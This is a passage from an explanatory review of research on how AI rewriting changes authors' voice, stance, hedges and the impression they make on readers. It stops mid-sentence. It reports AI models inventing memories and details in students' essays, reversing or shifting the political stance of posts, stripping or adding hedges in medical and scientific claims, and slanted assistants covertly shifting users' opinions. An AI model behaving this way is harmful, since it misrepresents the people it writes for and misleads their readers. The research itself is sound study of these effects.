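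The rewriting added 14 uses of "the" per 1,000 words and removed only three of "but", yet "but" contributes slightly more to the distance because its frequency normally varies very little. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) presents a way to break Delta distances down by word like this, so that a researcher can check in the text what produced the distance.

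A Delta of 1.3 means little by itself, because a person's writing style varies from day to day. If the employee's unassisted emails from two different months were also 1.3 apart, the rewrites would differ from the employee's usual style no more than the employee's own emails sometimes do. If the two months were only 0.4 apart, the rewriting would have changed the style by more than this normal variation.

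Delta also needs a lot of text. Researchers typically recommend 2,500 to 5,000 words for identifying an author. In the fifteen-word rota message, replacing one word with "the" would raise the frequency of "the" by 67 per 1,000 words, or nearly seven standard deviations in the example above.

Since the personal stories were far shorter than this, van Nuenen mainly used word length and measures of short character sequences to test whether rewrites still resembled their sources. For each rewrite, a program searched all 300 original stories for the closest one. When the prompt asked for an improvement, the program found the right story for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. A second check, which van Nuenen describes as Burrows's Delta, gave similar results of 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%. (The supplement lists summary measures for this check,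 such as the share of function words, so it wasn't quite the calculation above.)

These figures may make the loss of voice look worse than it was. If a model added five commas to every story, a rewrite might end up closest to a different original that already had more commas, even though the narrators still differed from each other as much as before. To find out how much this matters, a researcher could subtract the average change across all rewrites from each one before looking for its closest match.

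Each author also supplied only one story, so we can't tell whether the rewrite differs more from the original than another unedited story by the same person would.

### Models trained to recognise authors

An authorship embedding works like the embeddings researchers use to compare content, but the model that produces it has learned to tell authors apart. Researchers trained LUAR, one of the best-known models, on Reddit posts to give similar numbers to texts by the same author and different numbers to texts by different authors. With this approach, researchers don't have to decide beforehand which features matter. But people tend to return to the same subjects, so a model can learn to recognise an author by a favourite topic, such as cycling, rather than by voice.

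In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem with English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different styles. They trained a model to tell two translations apart, using different passages from each. The model was 94.9% accurate when the content of the test passages also indicated the translation. When the test included both translations of every passage, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model trained on both translations of every passage scored 86.7% on the same test, which suggests that the difference in style was learnable but the first model had mostly learned content.

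Developers have tried to keep style models from relying on topic. For the CISR model, they used pairs of texts by the same author on different topics. For StyleDistance, they used artificial examples designed to separate style from topic. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models and includes a group of tests that measure how well this works. In the simplest version, a model has to pick which of two texts matches the style of a third, and the wrong answer has the same topic as the third. Guessing would be right half the time, or less often in tests that involve more texts. LUAR averaged only about 11% across the group, so it seems to have usually chosen by topic. CISR averaged 32%, and the best version of StyleDistance averaged 46%.

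But the models that are best at ignoring topic aren't always the best at finding authors. LUAR scored up to 78 out of 100 and StyleDistance 50 at finding other texts by the same author in a large pool, a task where topic helps. In another test, models judged whether two texts had the same author, where chance would score 50. LUAR scored 87 when topic could help and 61 when it couldn't. The highest score without help from topic was only 66, by CISR.

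Counting markers only partly avoids the problem. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites George Mikros and Eleni Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-neutral markers were correlated with topic.

Author classifiers can overestimate how much voice a rewrite has kept, because they can also use topic to identify the author. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a classifier that scored 53.2% at identifying authors still scored 31.0% on texts that kept the topic but not the author's style. A rewrite with none of the author's style could therefore appear to have kept more than half of it.

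### Can a program still find the author?

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used many texts per author, all written before modern generative AI, whereas van Nuenen had only single stories. They set some of the texts aside and tested whether LUAR could match these to the right author before and after a model rewrote them "for clarity and professionalism". They used the difference in accuracy to measure how much of the author's voice the rewriting had erased.

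| Type of text | Authors | Chance | Original texts | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The figures for original texts measure how recognisable authors are given the normal variation in their writing. Heavy rewriting of blogs and emails clearly changes the writing by much more than this normal variation.

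The style of the news articles also changed, but LUAR could still identify the journalists by topic because each covered a fixed subject. On the same articles, a simpler method based on short runs of letters and words lost 10 points, and one based only on function words also did much worse. Someone who had tested only LUAR on news might have wrongly concluded that rewriting doesn't harm voice.

Heavier editing caused larger losses. On the blogs, the simpler method lost 38.5 points after heavy rewriting but only 5 after a grammar correction. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced that method's loss, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the author. The main rewriting model was very small, but Malik and Awan also tried two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, whose rewrites lowered scores by about 60 points on the blogs. The loss therefore wasn't limited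 to the small model, though both commercial models are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

Malik and Awan built LUAR's profile of each author from original texts only, so a change common to all the rewrites could explain part of the loss here too. A manager who had only ever received the employee's rewritten emails might learn to recognise what was left of their voice. Some of it does seem to survive. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author from eight original posts. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at around 50%, still ten times the rate expected by chance.

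### When a group becomes more alike

Some of the most widely reported evidence concerns whole groups of writers. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. They gave each text a combined score for writing complexity and measured how much the scores varied. According to their summary, rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average fell by a smaller amount, 11% to 29%.

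The main results cover two prompts, one to rephrase the text and one to correct its syntax and grammar. The variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and type of text. It fell in one other, but not significantly, and it rose by about a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the scientific papers.

A smaller variance doesn't mean that any particular author has lost their voice. For example, ten people's sentences might average 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 28 words. If a model moves everyone halfway towards the group average of 19, the variance falls by three-quarters, but a reader could still tell the terse writers from the long-winded ones. The variance wouldn't change if the model instead gave each person somebody else's average, even though everyone would have lost their usual sentence length.

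The two can also move in opposite directions in practice. In van Nuenen's study, asking Claude to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in the markers but made the narrators' rewritten stories more alike. The stories' overall spread shrank by 9% when Claude rewrote them without the request and by 16% when it rewrote them with it.

Sourati and colleagues came closer to measuring individual voice when they tested whether programs could still infer personal traits from rewritten texts. Accuracy, measured with F1 (which counts both missed cases and false alarms), fell by about six percentage points on average. The programs had not been much better than guessing to begin with, so this drop removed much of their advantage. For age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, when guessing would give 0.244, so the programs lost about 85% of their advantage. For gender, politics, personality,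 empathy and moral values, they lost between about 36% and 52%.

The programs also became more likely to mislabel authors as older, male or Democrats. According to Nature Asia, rewriting weakened the link between pronoun use and extraversion, but the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained.

### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first, such as how often they use articles. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two models to infer authors' native language from scientific abstracts. The eight groups included British and American English. The researchers estimated each author's background from names and institutions, so some labels may be wrong.

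The better model's F1 score was 0.726 for papers up to 2015, 0.637 for 2016–2022 and 0.620 for 2023–2025. Most of the decline came before language models were in wide use, and the later drop was not significant. Utami and Sasano suggest that better machine translation had already started to make academic English more uniform, though changes in topics and in who publishes could also have contributed.

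AI rewriting had a larger effect than the passage of time. When the researchers had three models rewrite the abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to full improvement, F1 scores fell by a further 0.15 to 0.35. The drop is probably smaller in practice, because not all authors put their whole abstract through a model.

Rewriting preserved British English especially poorly. Among the papers up to 2015, one model classified 56% of the British abstracts as British before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards, while more abstracts were labelled as American. A single word change can contribute to this. Changing "rota" to "schedule" in the rota message removes its most obviously British word, and a British author might care about that even if the rest of the message stayed the same.

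### What people notice

A large effect size doesn't mean that readers will notice a change. In van Nuenen's table, the variety of three-character sequences rose by 3.2%. Hardly anyone would notice that, but it counts as a very large effect because the stories differed so little on this measure to begin with. Contractions fell by nearly a third, which changes how a story sounds, yet the effect size is much smaller. Van Nuenen acknowledges that it is unclear which changes readers can perceive.

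Authors may accept a text that a program would not attribute to them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts sounded right, and wrote other texts without AI. Measured with LUAR, the edited drafts were still closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' own. Yet the participants judged the edited drafts to be as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. LUAR may have exaggerated the gap, because it is sensitive to topic and the unassisted texts were for different occasions. Still, the editing moved the drafts closer to each participant's own style than to other people's, so it did more than make them sound generally human.

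Readers and programs disagreed most clearly on the student posts that Li and colleagues rewrote to make them harder to trace. All three attribution methods they tried, including LUAR, did worse on the rewrites, but raters usually thought the rewrites sounded more like the original author than rival systems' rewrites did.

The system's design may explain this. It gives a language model posts by several students with similar styles, generates several candidate rewrites, and keeps one that is close to the students' average style. The result should sound like that type of student while hiding what is peculiar to one person. Raters who had seen only one post by the author could hardly have distinguished the author's own style from the group's. They also only chose which of two rewrites was closer.

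People who know the author would be better judges. Colleagues who have read years of the employee's messages might notice that a rewrite had dropped a favourite phrase, which no stranger would think to look for. None of these studies asked such readers.

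## What rewriting does to stance and argument

A rewrite can lose the author's voice and still argue for the same thing. Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether the argument stays the same in edited essays and in essays that people wrote with a model's help. Other researchers have tested political posts, short arguments, and sentences from science and medicine.

### The authors' own revisions as a yardstick

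The edited essays are opinion pieces about self-driving cars that 86 university students drafted in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to three small models: gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Because any revision is supposed to change the draft, it is useful that each AI revision can be compared with the student's own.

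The models' revisions moved the essays further on the embedding plots than the students' own revisions did, and a second embedding model showed the same pattern. The most striking claim is that this happened even with minimal edits and grammar corrections, but the prompts in the appendix weaken it considerably.

The "minimal edits" prompt was to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", with no instruction to keep the changes small. The results under that label are therefore about full rewrites of similar length.

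The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits, but in the main analysis the models also had the expert's comments, so a model that changed the argument may have been following those comments. The researchers also ran the grammar prompt without the comments, which seem to make a big difference. The scale on their chart of how often each word class occurs, such as pronouns or adjectives, goes down to −40% for grammar edits with comments, but only to about −10% without.

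Grammar edits also moved the essays much less than the other requests. The shifts marked on the embedding plots are 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for gpt-5-mini, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the same two models' "minimal" edits. So the study gives good evidence that small models change essays a lot when asked to rewrite them, but much weaker evidence that they do so when asked only to fix grammar. Haiku reversed a student's comparison in one grammar edit, which shows that these edits can go badly wrong, but not how often they do.

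### How much of the vocabulary changed

The researchers also compared word frequencies, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. A program works out each word's share of the first text (P) and of the second (Q), averages the two shares to get M, and measures how far each text is from that average:

JSD = ½ × the sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q × log₂(Q/M)

A word with the same share of both texts adds nothing, and a word that occurs in only one text adds half its share of that text. The result is 0 if the shares are all identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. (Some programs report the square root, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.)

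Changing "may" to "will" in the rota message gives a divergence of 0.07. The harmless rephrasing ("I think some of us could end up short under the new rota, and no one asked us") gives 0.27, and the heavy edit gives 0.63. The divergence measures how much of the vocabulary changed, which doesn't reliably indicate whether the meaning changed.

The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of gpt-5-mini's scored above 0.7. The "minimal" edits averaged 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the model, which is higher than the average for Haiku's general revisions, as one might expect from a prompt that asks for a rewrite.

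Pronoun use fell by 40% to 60% in the general revisions and by 31% to 56% in the "minimal" ones, while the students typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%. Removing pronouns affects the argument as well as the voice, because "I" and "my" often introduce personal experience, which was one of the students' main kinds of evidence. Positive language increased by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, less than the rough doubling described in the paper's introduction.

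### What the distances leave out

One essay in the appendix shows how a large shift differs from a change of position. The student begins with a car crash that injured a roommate's friends, weighs up self-driving cars, and ends up wary of them and unwilling to buy one. When revising the essay, the student kept most of the sentences but added a thesis that society should not popularise these cars, along with new paragraphs about inattention and lost jobs. The general revision by gpt-5-mini replaced most of the wording and supported "cautious, phased adoption", though its narrator still wouldn't buy a self-driving car.

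The two revisions changed the draft's position in opposite directions. The student's revision is probably much closer to the draft by any measure of wording, because it kept so many sentences. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that an AI should aim to produce what the person would have written with more time and effort. But no editor could have told from this draft that its author would end up opposing the technology.

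The AI versions also contain invented details that none of these measures would single out. The draft describes a slippery road but doesn't give a cause for the crash. The general revision makes the road icy and attributes the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment". The "minimal" edit adds that the accident "has haunted me". The expanded version has the narrator remember the journey as "laughing, distracted, in a rush", although the student wasn't in the car. A request for more detail hardly justifies making up memories, which the student would then have to explain to the roommate.

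Evidence from a different set of texts also suggests that people edit more conservatively than models. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared how people and models make arguments more suitable for a discussion. People tended to make self-contained edits that kept the meaning, while models often made scattered changes that notably altered it.

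### When people choose how much to use the model

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, and had the other 45 write alone. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users because these people reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with that. This leaves 27 heavy users.

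An AI judge classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Essays by heavy AI users were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. They weren't significantly less satisfied, but this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally satisfied.

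The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let the model write, and their essays would have been neutral anyway. This can be checked because random assignment should have put about the same share of undecided people in both groups. If heavy use attracted undecided people but didn't make essays more neutral, the light users would be neutral less often than the people who wrote alone, and all 55 people with access, taken together, would be neutral about as often as those who wrote alone. The headline result leaves out the light users, so it can't rule out this explanation.

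The paper infers that the AI-generated essays don't convey their users' actual opinions, but it has no earlier opinions to compare the essays with. The questionnaire before the task covered AI, writing habits and confidence, not money and happiness. The voice result is easier to accept, since we would expect text largely written by a model to feel less like one's own.

Still, the model plausibly made the essays more neutral. When one participant asked it how money leads to happiness, its answer began by describing the relationship as "complex and multifaceted". That participant was a light user and argued that money can lead to happiness, but someone who pasted in the answer would have submitted a neutral essay. This is a risk of having a model write the text, though, and is little evidence of what happens when a model edits a finished draft.

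The paper's third part, on peer reviews, has the same limitation, because nobody knows what the reviewers would have written without AI. It compares 9,000 reviews that a detection program classified as AI-generated with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers at a machine-learning conference. The AI reviews mentioned clarity less and reproducibility more. They also gave higher scores. The difference is "a full point" according to the abstract, but the averages in the text are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

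### Improving political posts

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve finished, human-written Twitter posts on six subjects. LinkedIn had a similar feature for more than two years. The prompts asked the models to improve the post or make it more engaging or more polished, and the models also had an instruction to keep the user's "voice and meaning".

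To measure opinion, the researchers averaged the embeddings of human posts labelled as in favour of a topic such as feminism, and separately averaged those of posts labelled as against it. A program then scored each new post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by which average it was closer to, combining the results from five embedding models. The bias of a rewrite is its score minus the original's. For example, a feminist's wry remark that wanting a better world apparently "makes me ugly" scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as a declaration of being "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.965, so the bias was +0.261.

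For each model and topic, the researchers estimated the average bias while accounting for the original stance, the particular post and the wording of the prompt. Accounting for the post matters because each model rewrote every post 15 times, and versions of the same post are not independent evidence.

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, shifted posts towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Most other models showed similar patterns. These estimates exclude rewrites that reversed the original's stance, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to post them. The appendix shows how often that happened.

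| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the study, reversed the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma did, but on three of these topics its reversals still went mostly in one direction.

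Some rewrites clearly reverse the writer's stance. One writer mocked alarm about summer ice and used a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B treated the sarcasm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with one for climate action. Another writer asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and Qwen3 32B changed this to "Are we ready to embrace the power of experience?"

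Other reversals may be errors in the scoring. On feminism, the program misclassified about 18% of the human posts. Removing insults from a hostile post could also make it read more like the supportive ones without changing what its author wants. A general shift towards positive language might explain why the models favoured both Clinton and Trump. It might explain the exception too, since many posts labelled as against atheism are devotional, and making them warmer would make them more religious. But tone is probably not the whole explanation. When Gemma drafted posts from one-sentence arguments, it turned 22% of the arguments for the death penalty into posts against it, but only 0.3% of the arguments against it into posts for it. Adding a political viewpoint to Gemma's instructions also shifted the bias in the expected direction, which suggests that the scores respond to opinion.

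Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own statements on each topic. The stance of these statements correlated with the bias of the models' rewrites at 0.41, so it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in bias (0.41 squared). The correlation is statistically significant, but it rests on five models and six topics, and the models are so similar that the 30 combinations are far from independent. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their rewrites shifted posts against it. A model's stated opinion is therefore an unreliable predictor of how it will edit.

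A small bias could matter more if many people's posts share it. In the researchers' simulations of social networks, where 60% of users had Gemma edit everything they posted, the average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of editing. The size of the shift depends heavily on how easily the simulated users change their minds.

### Writing a stance and reading it back

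All these studies rely on a program to decide what position a text takes, and the program can be wrong. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistakes in writing from mistakes in reading. They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument of up to 100 words. A fresh copy of the model then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. The study used no human text, so it tests whether models can convey a given position, which rewriting also requires.

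Over 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time in the standard set-up, when guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5.4 managed 59%, but its errors were very uneven:

| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | Recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

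The model almost always kept the writer's side but turned moderate positions into extreme ones. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme. This pattern also helps explain why the essays about money went the other way: a model may balance the arguments when it has no position to defend, and argue as strongly as it can when it has one.

The researchers then had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition, that "the use of AI should be abandoned". When the stance was "agree", most readers thought that each of the 20 arguments disagreed with the proposition, so the model had written the wrong position. When the stance was "disagree", most readers recognised the disagreement as moderate, but GPT-5.4 read it as strong, so the error was in its reading, not its writing. Individual readers matched the majority 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4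 matched it 47% of the time. The human figure is slightly inflated because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority.

One proposition is too few to estimate how much of the overall drift comes from reading. The study also had no human writers, who might find it just as hard to express "agree" but not "agree strongly" in 100 words. But the result is a good reason for caution when an AI judge rates a rewrite as more extreme than the original.

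### Hedges in science and medicine

Changing a hedge alters the strength of a claim but not the position it supports. In one radiology report, extra space behind the breastbone was possibly due to chronic lung disease, among other explanations. Belem and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B's paraphrase dropped the "possibly" and attributed the space to the disease. A doctor relying on that version might treat the patient too soon.

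The study tested five models, most of them small, on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table shows how often an AI judge found that the rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Request | Most faithful model | Least faithful model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Report the finding as a newspaper would | 44.3% | 75.3% |
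| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

The news versions often replaced cautious verbs with ones like "discovered". Repeated rewriting made more of the medical sentences sound too certain. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The researchers had chosen half the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or similar marker, so the rates in ordinary reports may differ.

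Hedging has also become less common in the abstracts of machine-learning papers. In *SciZoom* (2026), a large collection of these papers, words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. AI editing is a plausible cause, but the topics and the strength of the evidence may also have changed. A word count also misses the surrounding text, which, as Kaliutau points out, can strengthen or weaken a claim.

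The newest models can make the opposite mistake and weaken an author's claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims in them and retracted another 7.9%, stating that they didn't hold or hadn't been shown. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The older GPT-4o softened 15%, so newer OpenAI models had become more cautious with authors' claims.

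How much the models hedged depended heavily on the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used, and the models they tracked softened 3% to 11% of the claims. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as when asked for a paragraph that would survive review. It added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. These results don't contradict Belem and colleagues' evidence of lost hedges, because that study used simpler requests and mostly smaller models. Depending on the prompt, a rewrite might make an author's claim bolder or more timid.

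The models received only one paragraph at a time, so a qualification that the paragraph didn't support might still be justified by the rest of the paper. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. They found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations, but that a careful reader would learn nothing new from most of the qualifications it added.

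## What readers infer and what writers approve

Comparing two texts can show that a rewrite dropped a hedge or an exclamation mark. To find out whether that changed what readers think of the author, evaluators can compare what readers conclude from each version.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose AI editing removes most of the exclamation marks from a company's internal messages. The employees' manager may then find it easier to tell who is really upset if some employees used them only out of habit, but will find it harder if employees used them when they were upset. The messages become more alike in both cases, so measuring how much they vary doesn't show whether the editing helped or hurt the manager. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) use this argument to support measuring what readers can still infer.

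### How AI assistance changes the impression a writer makes

Röttger and colleagues ran five linked studies of political opinions, most of which measured readers' responses. In Study 1, each of 1,501 writers considered three proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory in the UK. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph on each proposal. For one proposal it worked from the writer's rating, for another from the list of reasons, and for the third from the writer's paragraph. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

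The researchers then gave the paragraphs to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, which covered political opinion, writing quality, personality, emotions and demographics. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, and their writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers also seemed more positive, and readers were more likely to think they were white, educated and well-off.

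In two-thirds of these cases, the AI had only a number or a list of reasons, so there was no draft to rewrite. The shifts were smaller when it had the writer's full paragraph, averaging 6.0 points for "improve" and 4.8 for "rewrite". The effect on extremity was strongest when the AI worked from the list of reasons, so the 4.5 points probably overstate the effect on a finished draft.

The analysis allowed for some readers giving higher ratings than others, but not for differences between writers or between proposals, because the software couldn't reliably fit a model that included them. This probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. That could matter for shifts of less than a point, but would hardly matter for a 23-point shift.

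### What the writers accepted

The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs. The writers then chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, and picked the AI's 63% of the time.

Yet when the researchers asked about AI assistance in general, about 69% of the writers objected to it making them seem more extreme, and 45% objected to it making them seem more moderate.

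Study 2 tested whether warnings would change what writers accepted. Most of its 669 new writers had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they could edit the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose a version. Depending on the group, the message described the two changes that writers in Study 1 had welcomed most (seeming clearer and more relevant), the two they had welcomed least (seeming more extreme and less open to changing their minds), or all four. Writers still preferred the AI's text, and the warnings had no significant effect, though each warned group had only 154 to 185 writers.

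### Did the writers miss the distortion?

The writers may have approved because they didn't notice the distortion. They may have seen a fluent paragraph supporting their view without realising that it made the case more forcefully than they had.

Research on a different kind of AI assistance makes this plausible. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to praise or criticise social media. The writers took up its ideas without noticing its influence, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text. The study is a poor guide to how often rewriting misleads people, because its assistant was deliberately slanted and helped with a first draft. But people who receive a rewrite can also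 edit it, so they have the same reason to feel in control, even though they can't correct a distortion they haven't noticed.

The results on warnings don't rule this explanation out. A writer who is warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme isn't told which sentence is responsible, so they could take the warning seriously, check the paragraph and still find nothing wrong. A better test would mark the words that made the claim stronger.

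### Did the AI say it better?

The other explanation is that the AI's version expressed the writers' opinions better than their own text did. Of those who preferred the AI's version, 52.1% said it reflected their opinion better. If they were right, some of the apparent distortion was a correction. Suppose a writer rates their agreement with a proposal at 90 out of 100, but argues for it so hesitantly that readers guess 70. An AI version that leads readers to guess 80 makes the writer seem more extreme, but it also reflects the writer's opinion more accurately.

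Röttger and colleagues asked writers some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made readers' impressions match the writers' own answers less closely. This is the best evidence against the idea that the AI usually expressed people's views better than they could. But the result covers AI assistance in general, including paragraphs that a model wrote from only a number. It is also an average, so readers' impressions might have become more accurate for the writers who said the AI reflected them better, and less accurate for everyone else.

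The data from Study 1 could help to settle this. Someone could check whether, in the cases where the writer said the AI's text was a better reflection, readers' guesses had moved towards the writer's own rating. If they had, many of those writers were probably right, but if the guesses had moved away, the writers were probably wrong about how they came across.

The reasons people give for a choice are weak evidence by themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. This person then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

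Those participants had no personal stake in the answers, and people are probably more alert when a text is about their own views. But Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people still noticed only a third to a half of the swaps at the time. The 52.1% therefore shows how many writers were willing to describe the AI's text as closer to their opinion, but perhaps not why they chose it.

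Using an AI writing assistant can also change the writer's opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant that offered slanted suggestions. Those who used it moved towards its position. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. A rewrite may have the same effect, so that it matches the author's opinion only because it changed that opinion. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking authors for their stance before and after they read the rewrite.

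Some writers may have noticed the stronger tone and accepted it for the sake of a clearer paragraph. Asking writers which version they would use to explain their opinion encourages that choice, because a clear paragraph that overstates the opinion can be more useful than an accurate but confusing one. Their approval is good evidence that they found the AI's text useful, but how many of them had noticed how it would make them look can't be determined from the data.

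### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether AI assistance changes what readers do and believe. In Study 4, 802 readers played a trust game. For each of four paragraphs, a reader received 20p and could send any part of it to the paragraph's author. The author would supposedly receive three times that amount and decide how much to return, so sending money made sense only if the reader trusted the author to share it. In fact, the researchers paid everyone a fixed return. In Study 5, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading paragraphs about them.

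Both studies used the same 400 pairs of human and AI-assisted paragraphs. The AI had changed readers' impressions a lot in half of the pairs and very little in the other half. In the pairs with large changes, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more and found the AI's text more persuasive.

Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for any change in how readers see the writer, including an improvement, so this result does not necessarily mean that misrepresenting people earns them trust. They sorted the pairs by the average change in 20 ratings, which included relevance and how knowledgeable the writer seemed. A pair in which the AI had turned a rambling paragraph into a well-informed one would therefore count as highly distorted. The result may partly reflect that people trust and believe better writing. To show that the unwelcome changes matter too, a study would need pairs that improved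 equally in quality but differed in, for example, how extreme the writer seemed.

Neither study tested how AI rewrites a finished text, because the AI wrote all its paragraphs from lists of reasons. The researchers had also removed every pair in which the writer preferred their own paragraph.

The extra trust may depend on readers not knowing about the AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers who learned of an AI's role doubted the author's sincerity or expertise. One reader rated an author as less trustworthy and sincere after learning that AI had produced 10% of a persuasive text. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people think a message reveals less about the sender's moral character when it is labeled as AI-assisted. But readers often have no such label. Chen and Chen cite research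 by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar in which most recipients of a personal message didn't consider that AI might have written it until someone told them.

### Can readers still tell senders apart?

Röttger and colleagues measured average shifts, which can't show whether readers can still tell one author from another. A manager could still pick out the angriest employee if polishing made everyone seem slightly calmer, but not if it made everyone seem equally calm.

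Chen and Chen tested this with MEZZO, a set of measurements that treats polishing as a channel between a sender and a reader. A sender in some state, such as hostility, writes a message, a language model polishes it, and the reader tries to infer the sender's state from the polished version. The messages came from existing collections that people had labelled for toxicity (how hostile or insulting a message is), politeness, emotional intensity, irony, empathy and distress. Labels for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and topic served as controls, because polishing should not change them.

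The main readers were language models trained on unpolished messages. To measure how much of a signal survives polishing, the researchers used this formula:

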